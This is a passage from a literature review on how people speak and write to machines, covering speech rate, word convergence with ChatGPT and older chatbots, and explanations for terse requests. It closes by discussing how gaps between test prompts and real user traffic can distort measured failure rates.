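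The two sets of findings are compatible if recognisers work best on speech similar to their training data. Song and colleagues note that older systems made more errors on both very slow and very fast speech. Rushed speech and exaggerated, word-by-word speech both differ from the training data, while a modest slowdown may do no harm or help a little.

An older dictation experiment fits this account well. *Speech and Speech Recognition During Dictation Corrections* (Vertanen, 2006) had 24 people read sentences naturally, then read them again to a computer that they believed was transcribing them. The second readings took 18% longer, even before any error appeared in the sentence being read. Three speech recognisers nevertheless made fewer errors on the second readings. One recogniser's error rate fell from 22.5% of words to 18.5%, and the other two improved by a percentage point or less. Practice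 may have helped, since the slower reading always came second.

When users repeated only a word or phrase, however, errors rose for all three recognisers. Those repetitions were slower and more exaggerated, but they also lacked the surrounding words that help a recogniser identify what was said. Vertanen compared matched recordings of the same words and found that exaggeration made two recognisers slightly worse and the third slightly better. The missing context may therefore have contributed more to the errors in spoken corrections than the articulation did.

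Recent speech recognisers don't respond to timing as people do. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) reports that changes in speaking rate affect Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, differently from human listeners, and suggests that Whisper's training data may have contained few large changes of rate. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) found that Whisper also uses vowel length differently from human listeners, so a stretched vowel that helps a person may not help the software.

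A speaker's natural speaking rate doesn't reliably predict recognition errors. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), the two fastest speakers had the most recognition errors, but the speaker with the best results was also fairly fast.

### Voice modes built on language models

The controlled experiments used scripted sentences and assistants that hold short exchanges. Newer voice agents built on large language models can hold long conversations, and people may speak to them differently. The evidence so far is mostly descriptive. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) contains 200 recorded conversations with AI agents, in which people spoke at about 104 words per minute and the agents at about 153. But the dataset has no matching conversations with human partners, so it can't show whether people slowed down for the agents.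 The agents also took almost four seconds on average to reply, which could have disrupted the rhythm of people's speech.

In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, language learners took about twice as long to start speaking after the AI as after a person (0.61 seconds against 0.32), but paused less within their own turns. Oviatt's participants, by contrast, paused more after errors. The AI's long turns could have caused these differences in the learners' timing, just as they could have affected the length of the learners' turns.

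### Recordings for testing voice systems

Two people chatting are addressing each other, and someone reading aloud may be addressing no one in particular, so recordings of either are not samples of speech to a device. Vertanen's participants changed how they read the same text when they believed a computer was listening.

A test can be too hard or too easy if its recordings don't match how people speak to assistants. Casual conversation can make it too hard because it contains fast, reduced speech that people might avoid with an assistant. Synthetic speech can make it too easy, and *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) notes that most test sets for spoken language models consist of synthetic speech in clean, uniform recordings. For *$S^3$-Bench* (2026), a test for scientific voice assistants, people checked that the synthetic questions were pristine and correctly pronounced. In Song and colleagues' study,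 Amazon's synthetic voices spoke 3.50 syllables per second at their normal setting, about a fifth slower than people asking Alexa to spell the same words.

*VoxMind* (2026), which describes a voice agent that uses software tools, gives some idea of how much test results depend on whether the speech is synthetic or human. On the same 150 requests, the agent scored 93.3% and 67.3% on two measures with synthetic speech, but 86.0% and 60.7% with human recordings. Some of that gap comes from the recording instructions, which led to deliberate stutters or hesitations in at least 40 of the human recordings. Those recordings test whether the agent copes with disfluent speech, but they don't show how often users produce it.

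Conversation between people can also be the wrong standard for judging whether a simulated user is realistic. *DuplexGen* (2026), a method for generating conversations between a user and an AI assistant, compares the simulated user's filler words and repetitions with those in Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between people. A close match would show that the simulated user talks as people do to each other, but not that it talks as they do to an assistant.

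Recordings made beside a real device still need sorting, because they can include speech meant for other people. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes a man who speaks softly to a companion so that a robot will not respond, then leans towards the robot to say goodbye. Some software uses such differences to select which speech to process. The detector in *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) relies partly on the louder, slower speech that people tend to use with devices, so it might miss users who talk to an assistant as they would to a friend.

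The same problem arises in medicine. Slow speech can be a sign of cognitive impairment, but Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025) point out in *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks* that most of the evidence comes from people talking to another person. A threshold based on those recordings could wrongly flag healthy people who slow down for Alexa. To find out whether speech rate still indicates impairment when people talk to a device, the paper analyses recordings of 89 people aged 65 to 94 reading commands to Alexa.

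## Taking up the machine's words and style

Imitation may explain some of the differences between how people address a machine and how they address a person, such as the language learners' longer turns with an AI. People also imitate each other. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) cites a telephone experiment with Dutch shopkeepers. When asked "At what time does your shop close?", they tended to answer "At 5 o'clock", but when asked "What time does your shop close?", they tended to answer "5 o'clock".

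Linguists call this movement toward a partner's usage convergence or alignment. Convergence differs from the level of a feature, which is how often someone uses it overall. Suppose two customers each write "please" in one message out of ten. The first does so regardless of what the other side writes, while the second does so mostly after a polite reply. They have the same level of politeness, but only the second converges.

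### A program's wording as a model

Programs of the 1980s that accepted ordinary English often failed because users phrased requests in ways the designers had not foreseen. In *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, Zoltan-Ford (1991) tested whether a program's own wording could reduce that variety. Forty-eight adults from Baltimore businesses used an inventory program to work through 30 office memos, such as one reporting that only one rust-coloured ashtray had survived a warehouse accident. Half the participants typed and half spoke. In this Wizard of Oz study, a hidden experimenter turned their messages into commands.

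One version of the program wrote full sentences, such as "Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?" Another wrote in a clipped style, as in "Enter, change or display product?" Participants averaged 4.94 words per message with the full-sentence version, which itself averaged 5.1, and 3.08 with the clipped version, which averaged 2.9.

Zoltan-Ford also varied how strict the program was. The lenient version carried out any request, however worded, while the strict version rejected every message that departed from its vocabulary and phrasing. One participant asked the strict version what the company charged for small waste-paper baskets, got an error message, and eventually typed "I need to retrieve an item". Users matched the program's wording in about 90% of first attempts at a task with the strict version, and 35% with the lenient one.

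Even with the lenient version, 78% of messages contained the program's own verb, but the program listed its verbs in its questions, so users may have been choosing from that list. Participants often missed a full match by adding "please" or by writing "I would like to" instead of "I want to". Several explained afterwards that they usually said "would like" to people.

The experiment shows that the length of people's messages to a machine depends partly on how the machine writes. It can't show whether people imitate machines more or less than they imitate each other, because all the participants thought they were using a computer.

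### The same partner with different labels

*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) describes five experiments that compared how people imitate machines and other people. Participants took turns with a partner, sometimes choosing the picture that matched the partner's description and sometimes naming a picture themselves. They believed that the partner was either a person or a computer, but a script supplied all the partner's responses. The experiments tested whether participants would repeat the partner's word for an object, such as "sofa", when they could have used another, such as "couch".

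Participants tended to repeat their partner's word in both text and speech. They did so more when they thought the partner was a computer, and more with a supposedly basic computer than with a supposedly advanced one. Since the partner's responses came from a script, this is good evidence that beliefs about a partner can affect convergence. One likely reason is that speakers who doubt a machine's competence see a word it has already used as a safe choice.

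In their 2010 review, Branigan and colleagues contrast such deliberate or semi-deliberate choices with priming, in which reading or hearing a word makes it easier to produce soon afterwards. Priming does not depend on beliefs about the partner, so priming alone should produce the same convergence whether the partner is labelled a computer or a person. The review concludes that people generally converge more with computers than with each other.

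Other experiments have not found this difference. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes spoken tasks in which people took up the words and sentence structures of computer and human partners to the same degree. People rated a robotic voice as less competent than a more humanlike one, but they did not take up more of the robotic voice's language.

Dunn and Cai (2025), in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, studied whether people copy a partner's habit of using redundant adjectives. An adjective is redundant if the listener doesn't need it, such as "blue" in "blue square" when there is only one square. In three online experiments, British participants and a scripted partner took turns describing one of four shapes. The partner either always or never included redundant adjectives, and was presented as either a human or a computer. To make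 this believable, participants waited about 40 seconds for the "human" to join and about 7 seconds for the "computer" program to load.

| Experiment | Redundant descriptions with a redundant partner | With a non-redundant partner | With a "computer" and a "human", overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: typed descriptions | 55.7% | 16.3% | 39.6% and 30.1% |
| 2: partner uses different adjectives | 59.0% | 18.4% | 39.5% and 37.8% |
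| 3: partner speaks | 68.1% | 15.4% | No significant difference |

The large gap between the two kinds of partner reflects convergence. In the second experiment, participants described shapes that were red or blue and big or small, while their partner used only adjectives they would not need, such as "orange" and "dark". Participants therefore copied the habit of adding detail, not the adjectives themselves.

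The label made no significant difference to convergence in any of the experiments. In the first two, the estimated influence of the partner's habit was slightly weaker with a "computer", the opposite of what Branigan and colleagues found for words. In the first experiment, participants gave the "computer" more unnecessary details overall, but they adjusted to its habits about as much as to a person's.

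However, whether the difference in level is significant depends on which participants are included. Dunn and Cai excluded 65 people who did not believe the label, which left 165 participants with a "computer" and 110 with a "human". If the doubters mostly came from the "human" groups, as these numbers suggest, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable. With the doubters included, the difference in level was no longer significant in the first experiment but became significant in the second. The label showed no effect on convergence in either experiment, with or without the doubters.

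Participants in the first experiment rated the "computer" almost as competent as the "human", at 6.56 and 6.71 out of 7, so doubts about its competence could have had little effect on convergence. That may explain why the results differ from those of 2011, but people may also converge differently on words than on redundant details.

### Convergence in ChatGPT conversations

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured convergence in WildChat with a formula from earlier research on human dialogue. For a speaker B who replies to A, and a feature t that a message either has or lacks:

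Conv(B → A, t) = P(B's reply has t, given that A's message has t) − P(B's reply has t)

Suppose a user writes a negation, such as "not" or "never", in 32% of all replies to ChatGPT, but in 40% of replies to messages that contain one. The user's score is 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08. A user whose figures are 12% and 20% also scores 0.08, because the score subtracts each user's overall rate. A score of zero means that ChatGPT's use of a feature makes no difference to how often the user uses it, and a negative score means that the user uses it less often in reply.

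Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations of 2 to 10 exchanges in each of eight languages. Blevins examined nine classes of function words, such as pronouns, articles and negations, and the 100 most frequent nouns in each set of conversations. Where a suitable dictionary existed, Blevins kept only nouns that had a synonym, so that each noun represented a choice of word.

For comparison, Blevins used two English collections of conversations between people. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations by learners of English, and the Ubuntu corpus contains chats in which people get technical help with a computer operating system.

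| Who is converging (English) | Function words, average | Negations | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT toward its users | .068 | .213 | .442 |
| Users toward ChatGPT | .035 | .081 | .141 |
| DailyDialog speakers | .036 | −.005 | .132 |
| Ubuntu, person asking for help | .022 | .012 | .104 |
| Ubuntu, person giving help | .020 | .011 | .103 |

Users converged toward ChatGPT's language about as much as people converge toward each other's. ChatGPT's convergence scores were about twice as high as its users' on function words and three times as high on nouns. Negations were an exception, because users converged on them but neither collection of conversations between people showed significant convergence. Blevins suggests that ChatGPT's own strong convergence on negations may lead users to converge too.

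ChatGPT also converged more than its users in the other seven languages. Its average scores for function words ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian, while users' scores ranged from .016 in Chinese to .052 in Italian. The Italian dictionary covered only five of the nine classes, and one of them, quantifiers such as "many", had by far the highest scores, so the high Italian averages don't show that Italians are unusually accommodating.

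Convergence did not build up steadily during conversations. Blevins fitted 32 trend lines, covering users and ChatGPT on both kinds of feature in each language. Only ten showed a significant change, with some rising and others falling.

### Ordinary convergence from a different level

These results are compatible with Zhang and Yu's finding that customers write less politely to a chatbot than to a person, because people can start from a different level and still converge at the usual rate. Suppose customers thank a human agent in 30% of messages, rising to 38% after the agent thanks them, and thank a chatbot in 10%, rising to 18% after it thanks them. They are much less polite to the chatbot, but their convergence score is 0.08 in both cases.

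The two studies also looked at different parts of a conversation. Zhang and Yu rated mostly opening messages, while Blevins could score only messages that followed a reply from ChatGPT. A customer's expectations can make the first message terse, and the chatbot's reply can then influence the wording of the next one.

### The effect of message length

The comparison between users and ChatGPT measures convergence in a way that assumes both sides write messages of similar length, a limitation that Bhatt and Rios (2021) point out in *Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions*. But chatbots write much more than their users. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) sampled conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o from a later release of WildChat and found a median message length of 18 tokens for users and 271 for the model.

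An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the word "market" appears in 10% of the user's messages and in 30% of the model's, because the model's are longer, and that both messages contain the word in 9% of adjacent pairs, whether the user or the model wrote first. The model uses the word in 90% of its replies to user messages that contain it, so it scores 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The user uses it in 30% of replies to model messages that contain it, and so scores 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The model's score is three times the user's, although the overlap is the same in both directions.

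Some of the gap in the WildChat scores may therefore come from how the scores are calculated. But other methods also show strong convergence by models. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen open models write replies in existing human conversations, then compared these with what the person had originally said at that point. In about four fifths of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model reused significantly more of the previous message's words than the person had. Models trained to follow instructions generally converged less than those without this training.

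Reply length also complicates the comparison between ChatGPT users and people talking to each other. A long reply almost always contains a preposition. If 97% of ChatGPT's replies contained one, no user could score above 0.03 on prepositions, because there would be almost no replies without one for comparison. The formula may therefore understate how much users adjust their use of very common words to match ChatGPT's.

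Scores can also be biased upward, because people can repeat ChatGPT's words without changing their style. Someone who stays on the subject of code will keep using the word "code", and someone who pastes ChatGPT's answer back into the chat repeats all its words. The figures are good evidence that convergence doesn't collapse when people write to ChatGPT, but they can't show that the rates are exactly equal.

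### Older bots and changes in pronouns

Bhatt and Rios had reached a different conclusion with chatbots that predate ChatGPT. In the two sets of conversations they examined most closely, people converged toward the bots' pronoun use less than the bots converged toward the people's. In conversations between two people, both sides converged equally on average.

Bhatt and Rios used this difference to detect bots from the human side of a conversation. They trained a detector on one group of datasets, tested it on another, and scored it by averaging its performance on conversations with and without a bot. The detector averaged .584 using only the person's convergence scores, compared with .489 for random guessing and .462 using only the scores of the partner, who might be a bot. Adding counts of the types of words the person used raised the average to .660, which is better than random guessing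 but far too low to identify a bot reliably.

Bhatt and Rios give two explanations. The first is that the bots often made no sense. One bot asked a person's hair colour after the two had discussed it, then replied to the answer with "I know the feeling". The person wrote back "What?", which didn't match the bot's use of "I". The second is that people sometimes tested the bot instead of chatting with it, for example by asking whether it was a robot.

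Blevins argues that fluent models have removed the first obstacle, so people now converge with them as they do with each other. This is plausible, but many people in the older datasets were evaluating chatbots, while most WildChat users presumably wanted help with something. Giving people the same task with either a coherent or an incoherent partner would separate the effect of fluency from that of purpose.

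Chen and colleagues examined whether people write more like the model as a conversation goes on. They took 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o and compared each user message with the model's previous reply, then with a random reply from a different conversation. If a message resembles the previous reply more than the random one, the extra similarity is specific to that conversation rather than common to ChatGPT users in general. They made the same comparison for the model's messages.

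The extra similarity in function words was 1.8 times as large for the model as for users. The model's was strongest in its first reply, then settled at a lower, steady level. Users' extra similarity grew by about 0.004 per turn, on a scale from 0 to 1. This growth came only from "you", "I" and their related forms, and was strongest in conversations that did not fit categories such as coding or creative writing.

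This effect is small on average. Without the comparison with random replies, similarity rose in only 50.2% of conversations. Users also wrote "I" less often as conversations went on, making their writing more like that of GPT-4o, which seldom uses the word. People in recorded telephone calls also said "I" less over time, so imitation may not be the cause. But a general decline should also make users' writing more like the model's replies in other conversations, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

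Chen and colleagues suggest that the change in pronouns may reflect a change in how users present themselves. They did not measure personality or users' feelings toward the model, so this remains speculation.

Blevins found no steady rise, but that is consistent with this growth. Blevins measured how strongly each message responds to the one before, and two speakers can become more alike over many turns even if that response stays constant.

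Neither study is much evidence about current models, because the conversations were with GPT-4o and earlier ChatGPT models. In the seven languages other than English, ChatGPT converged more than its users, but we can't tell whether those users behaved as they would with a person, because both of Blevins's collections of conversations between people are in English.

### Later messages in a test

Because people take up a model's words and style, their later messages in a conversation depend partly on which model they were talking to. Suppose a tester sends a new model a user's first three messages from a WildChat conversation. The user wrote the third message after reading two replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and may have borrowed words from them. If the new model uses other terms, or answers in two sentences where the old one wrote a page, the third message may fit the conversation poorly.

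Replaying the same user messages to every model makes the models easier to compare, but those messages were written in response to another model. In live conversations, users respond to the model being tested, but each model then gets different messages. Users of Zoltan-Ford's full-sentence program wrote messages 60% longer than users of the clipped program, even though both groups had the same memos to deal with. If longer messages were easier to interpret, the full-sentence program would have had an easier test because of how it wrote.

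People's use of function words moves toward the machine's by a few percentage points, which is unlikely to change many of the model's answers by itself. Their message length and choice of nouns can shift much further.

Users also learn to avoid wording that fails. With the strict full-sentence version of Zoltan-Ford's program, 65% of participants' first attempts matched its wording in the first ten tasks and 95% in the last ten. Messages from the end of those sessions would have suggested that the program could handle almost anything its users wrote, because by then they had stopped writing most of what it rejected. Opening messages from new users would better show what it could not handle.

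## Why people change their language

Users of Zoltan-Ford's strict program changed their wording because the program rejected everything else. The telecommunications company's customers worded their messages differently depending on whether they thought an employee might read along, even before Lisa had rejected anything. No single cause obviously explains both. Researchers have proposed four causes, and each leads to different predictions about what will happen as models become fluent.

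### Four explanations

People may expect a machine to understand less than a person would, and so choose wording they think it can handle. How they change their wording depends on how they imagine the machine works. Someone who pictures a program matching keywords will type "paris flight hotel june", while someone who pictures a program that takes everything literally will spell out the year of an appointment. The explanation is hard to refute because almost any change fits some idea of the machine. But if this explanation is right, people should start to address a machine more as they would a person when they come to think it more capable.

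People may also feel that there is no one to impress or offend. Greetings, thanks and full sentences take effort, and they earn goodwill from people but not from a machine. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) treats it as obvious that an insult does not hurt an AI assistant. If this explanation is right, people would drop the courtesies but keep the information the task requires. The courtesies would return if a person might read the messages, even if the machine stayed the same.

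The "computers are social actors" (CASA) account predicts little change. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) hold that people's interactions with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural". Their argument is partly evolutionary. For almost all of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so people evolved automatic responses to social behaviour and now respond to a computer's praise in the same way. Reeves and Nass think neither knowledge nor experience removes the response.

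Lastly, people may follow routines they learned from search boxes, phone menus and earlier assistants. They keep using wording that worked before until it fails or they find something better. Two people with the same opinion of a chatbot should then write to it differently if they learned on different systems.

| Explanation | What should change people's language | Difference from language to a person as models become fluent |
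|---|---|---|
| Limited understanding | Signs that the machine understands more or less | Shrinks as people notice the improvement |
| No one to impress | A person who might read the messages | Remains, mainly in politeness |
| Social actors | Social cues, such as a voice or praise | Small from the start |
| Learned routines | Experience with other systems | Shrinks slowly, and is smallest in people without the old habits |

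### The politeness experiment and its replications

The best-known evidence for the social-actors account is an experiment that Clifford Nass and colleagues published in 1994. A computer showed Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, told them they had answered eight correctly, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance, some on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room.

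People usually rate an interviewer more favourably when he asks about himself than when someone else asks about him. In one experiment, students did the same with a computer. Their ratings of it averaged 5.6 when it asked the questions itself and 4.5 when another computer asked them. The program had no voice or face and never called itself "I", so the students had little reason to think of it as a person. But each group had only ten students.

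Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants in the Netherlands. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations. The replication was large enough to detect a difference a third of that size, though it could have missed a smaller one.

Heyselaar suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite in both rooms. The averages fit this explanation, since both are close to the original rating for the computer that asked about itself. However, students in another country thirty years later may simply have liked the tutor more.

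Heyselaar favors the explanation that people treat only new technology as a social actor. She cites studies that found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016, and others that found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This pattern is weak support, because the chatbot was not obviously more familiar in 2003 than the navigation system was in 2005.

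Related experiments with robots have also produced evidence against the account. The entry *Are People Polite to Computers?* in FORRT's replication database lists one replication of a 1999 paper by Nass's group. That replication, a 2020 study, adapted the idea to robots and did not find the effect. In *One size fits all?* (2026), participants were less considerate towards robots than towards people, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots.

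None of these studies measured how people word a request, and someone can rate a computer kindly and still give it blunt orders. Experiments that randomly assigned people an addressee contradict the account's prediction about language more directly. People wrote shorter messages to a chatbot than to a doctor, and shorter messages to Lisa alone than to Lisa with human colleagues.

The evidence still supports a weaker version of the account. Many people return a machine's greeting, and people adopt ChatGPT's words about as much as each other's. Gambino, Fox and Ratan, in *Building a Stronger CASA* (2020), argue that the account needs extending because people and technologies have both changed. In their version, people apply scripts they have developed for dealing with media as well as scripts from human conversation. Their version is more plausible, but it is much closer to the idea of learned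 routines and no longer predicts that people will treat machines like people.

### Telling customers that a person may read along

The telecommunications experiment is the most direct test of whether having no one to impress matters, because every customer used the same chatbot. The notice about human colleagues in the greeting lengthened customers' messages and raised their average complexity, as measured by a readability formula, from 19.4 to 21.8. This increase is small compared with the variation between customers, which was about 30 points.

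Gnewuch and colleagues looked for the reason people change their language in their second experiment, which had 288 participants and involved a high phone bill. No employee took part in the chats. To make the notice that an employee was stepping in believable, the researchers delayed the chatbot's next message by 50 seconds. After the chat, participants answered four questions about how much they had cared about making a good impression.

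| What participants saw | Concern about impression (1 to 7) | Words per message | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither notice | 2.74 | 7.11 | 9.7 |
| Notice in the greeting | 3.66 | 9.02 | 15.3 |
| Notice when an employee seemed to step in | 3.51 | 10.61 | 16.2 |
| Both notices | 3.54 | 12.26 | 16.4 |

Participants who saw either notice cared more about the impression they made, and those who cared more wrote in a fuller style. Gnewuch and colleagues conclude that this concern causes the effect. They found that participants' ratings of competence and warmth could not explain it, which counts against limited understanding as the main cause.

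In Gnewuch and colleagues' statistical model, though, people's concern about the impression they make accounts for only about a third of the greeting notice's effect on style. The researchers call this full mediation because the remaining two thirds are not statistically significant, but with 288 participants, a real effect of that size could easily miss significance. The averages also suggest another cause, since people who saw both notices wrote the longest messages but were no more concerned about their impression than people who saw one.

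The other cause could still involve understanding. A customer who knows that an employee will handle whatever the chatbot can't risks less by writing a full sentence. Ratings of the chatbot's competence might not capture this, because knowing about the employee need not change the customer's opinion of the chatbot. Participants also reported their concern only after the chat, so some may have inferred it from how carefully they had written.

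Other evidence suggests that an audience matters. Gnewuch and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people worried less about asking a customer service chatbot naive questions because they did not feel judged. Lotze compares German speakers' conversations with older chatbots and with Alexa. In real customers' conversations with the chatbots, she counted between 1.5 and 6 expressions per conversation that people would avoid with each other, such as bare commands, vulgar language and abrupt exits. Participants in a laboratory experiment with Alexa gave bare commands but used no vulgar language, which Lotze attributes to the experimenter's presence. The comparison is only suggestive, because Alexa also differs from the older chatbots in many ways.

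Customers in Zhang and Yu's study were less polite to a chatbot than to an employee but gave it about as much information. Having no one to impress explains this well. It explains less well why people reporting symptoms left out details that would have helped to judge how urgent their case was. They may have doubted that a chatbot could use those details, or they may have put less effort into the report.

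### What people expect a fluent chatbot to understand

The evidence that people change their language because they expect a machine to have limited understanding is strongest when the machine makes errors or seems basic. People repeat themselves more slowly after a recognition error, and in one set of experiments they reused more of a computer's words when they thought it was a basic model. Today's chatbots rarely fail to parse a sentence, but it is unclear whether people still expect them to fail.

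In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) tested what people expect a chatbot to understand. They played 327 students, almost all native German speakers, recordings of ChatGPT's voice function narrating short scenes. In one, a student, Hannah, asks a chatbot how long the cafeteria will be open. The chatbot tells her she has another half hour, but she finds the doors locked and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria."

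In scenes like this, participants took the remark as sarcastic 82% of the time and said that the chatbot would do so 36% of the time. When the cafeteria was open, they said that the chatbot would take it as sarcastic about 1% of the time. When asked which of two replies the chatbot would give, they picked the one that fitted a sarcastic remark, such as an apology, 18% of the time after a bad outcome and 4% after a good one.

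A person who had not heard about the locked doors would probably miss the sarcasm too, so the drop from 82% to 36% need not reflect a low opinion of the chatbot. Petrasch and Jucks instead emphasise the rise from 1% to 36%, which suggests that many people credit the chatbot with knowledge it doesn't have, a mistake people also make about each other. The study had no human addressee for comparison, and its participants judged other people's conversations without writing anything themselves. Still, it gives little sign that frequent users, about three quarters of the sample, expect a fluent chatbot to be slow to understand.

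If people wrote tersely to machines mainly because machines understood little, they should now write to chatbots, which understand more, much as they write to people. If they still leave out greetings and thanks, the more likely reason is habit or the lack of an audience.

### Old habits and new ones

Lotze makes the fullest case for learned routines. She argues that people's idea of what they are operating lags behind the technology, a delay that the linguist Ulrich Schmitz calls "stylistic inertia". Users of the first language interfaces wrote as if entering code. Later users treated chatbots like a search engine, or answered "ok" and "continue" as if pressing the Enter key. In a small study by Lotze and a colleague, some people planning a trip or writing an essay with ChatGPT typed isolated keywords or just "next", although the model could handle much more.

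Some of this evidence fits limited understanding equally well. The participant who asked Alexa for "5 Tickets Gemäldegalerie Alte Meister" was on a sixth attempt at the task, and the same person's other keyword request, "Thomas Mann Nobelpreis", was a third attempt. The keywords may have come from a search habit, but this person apparently turned to them after other attempts had failed.

In the second telecommunications experiment, people who often used customer service chatbots wrote in a less human-oriented style, even after the researchers controlled for how each person had described the problem before the chat. Older participants wrote in a more human-oriented style. Both results are consistent with learned routines. However, participants' past experience was not randomly assigned, and people who like brief exchanges may choose chatbots more often.

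The best evidence on change over time comes from WildChat. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025) used language models to divide 211,414 opening requests into four parts. These were the task, background or material for it, any role given to the model, and the remaining wording. In "Can you help me to write an article about jogging?", the first five words are remaining wording and the rest is the task. By separating the parts, researchers can compare how people ask regardless of what they want.

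Zhu and colleagues compared these requests to ChatGPT with requests that Wikipedia editors and users of a question-and-answer site had made to each other. The messages to ChatGPT had less wording around the task, and that wording varied less. This remained true when the researchers kept only messages that showed signs of addressing someone, such as "you" or a greeting. But an editor asking a volunteer for a favour and someone asking ChatGPT for an article have different reasons to be tactful, so the difference may not be due entirely to addressing a machine.

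To study the effect of experience, the researchers followed 2,092 people who had used the site for more than two weeks and started at least ten conversations. In their first conversation, most people sent only a request or two. By the twentieth, many more combined a request with context. Old search habits alone would produce the opposite change. The finding matches Lotze's observation that ChatGPT users move from keywords to fuller prompts once they see that it can handle them.

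However, context includes any text the model is given to work on. Someone who asks for a poem in April and pastes in a report for editing in June has added much more context but may still address the machine in the same way. A person's first recorded conversation may also not have been their first with a chatbot, because ChatGPT had been available for months before WildChat's collection began.

People also settled into their own habitual ways of wording requests. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the wording around each request differed from that person's previous one, and the difference kept shrinking as people gained experience. It shrank much less when the researchers shuffled each person's requests into random order, so the trend is not explained only by some people having a fixed style throughout. Consecutive conversations may also be alike because they concern the same task, although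 the researchers removed near-identical conversations and those started in quick succession.

Habits may also carry over between models. When a new version of GPT-4 arrived on the site, people's wording became less varied with both it and the existing GPT-3.5 model. GPT-3.5 had not changed, so what it could understand does not easily explain the shift. But the site's users or their tasks may have changed at the same time, and wording became more varied again after another change of models around March 2024.

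*Machine-Facing English* proposes that such habits are becoming a shared register. Kim and Yi argue that repeated use of AI systems makes rigid, very explicit phrasing normal because machines process it more accurately. This explanation combines the machine's limited understanding with people's learned routines. Their observations from product tests can help researchers choose which features to look for, but they don't show how common those features are or whether people learned them from machines. People testing a product also have a particular reason to give it clear, single commands. The personal formulas in WildChat are better evidence of habit, but they don't establish a shared register, because a person can consistently phrase requests in a way that nobody else does.

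### How the explanations fit together

The theory that people treat machines as social actors explains the change least well, though it helps explain why messages to machines still resemble human conversation so much. The theory that people have no one to impress has the best experimental support for typed requests, but even there it probably accounts for less than half of the effect. The idea that people adjust to a machine's limited understanding explains more of what they do in speech, after errors, and with systems that seem basic. Learned routines fit the differences between users and the slow changes in their wording, but the evidence for them is weaker because no experiment has given people different histories with machines.

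The causes can also reinforce each other. Someone whose speech recogniser kept failing in 2010 could have learned to speak in short commands. They may still use these with a system that understands ordinary speech, because the commands work and no one is there to find them rude. Such a habit could outlast the belief that produced it, so asking people what they now think a chatbot understands would not explain their wording.

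The explanations that fit best imply that different parts of a message will change in different ways as models improve. Users will probably supply more background as they learn what a model can do with it, which could make their requests longer than many they would send to a colleague. They have less reason to start using greetings and thanks again, unless they come to care what a chatbot thinks of them or suspect that someone else is reading.

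## When test prompts and real traffic differ

Test prompts that read nothing like real messages can still measure a model's failure rate accurately. If the model handles terse and polished requests equally well, for example, a test with only polished requests will give the right rate. The measurement is wrong only if the prompts differ from real traffic in a way that changes how often the model fails.

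### What can differ

Let X be everything a model receives before it replies, and Y the outcome, such as whether the reply counts as a failure. Every body of conversations has a joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of input and outcome. Distribution shift means that P(X, Y) in use differs from P(X, Y) in testing or training. Because P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), the shift can be in the inputs, in the outcomes for a given input, or in both. Statisticians call a change in P(X) covariate shift.

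Test prompts usually differ from real messages in several ways at once, but the research on how people address machines is mostly about wording. "Please explain how I can cancel my contract" and "cancel contract how" differ in wording. A question about roaming charges differs from both in topic. Adding four answers lettered A to D changes a request's format, and sending the request after ten exchanges changes the conversation length.

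### From a difference in style to a wrong failure rate

Suppose that every message belongs to some style g. Let p(g) be the share of messages in that style and r(g) the model's failure rate on them. The overall failure rate is the sum over all styles:

R = Σ p(g) r(g)

In an invented example, a model fails on 2% of terse messages and 0.5% of polished ones. If 10% of the test messages are terse, the measured failure rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.65%. If 60% of real messages are terse, the failure rate in use is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 1.4%, more than twice as high, even though the model's failure rate on each style is unchanged.

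If the model instead failed on 1% of messages in either style, the failure rate would be 1% in both the test and real traffic, whatever the mix of styles. With two styles, the gap equals the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in failure rates, which in the earlier example is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 percentage points. If either difference is zero, so is the gap. Even strong evidence that people write tersely to chatbots therefore bears only on the difference in shares.

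### Changes of mix and changes of behaviour

The example assumes that the model fails on terse messages equally often in the test and in use. Without that assumption, the gap has two parts:

R_dep − R_test = Σ (p_dep(g) − p_test(g)) r_test(g) + Σ p_dep(g) (r_dep(g) − r_test(g))

The first sum measures the change in mix, because it keeps the test's failure rates and changes only how common each style is. The second measures the change in behaviour on messages of the same style. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a general version of this split.

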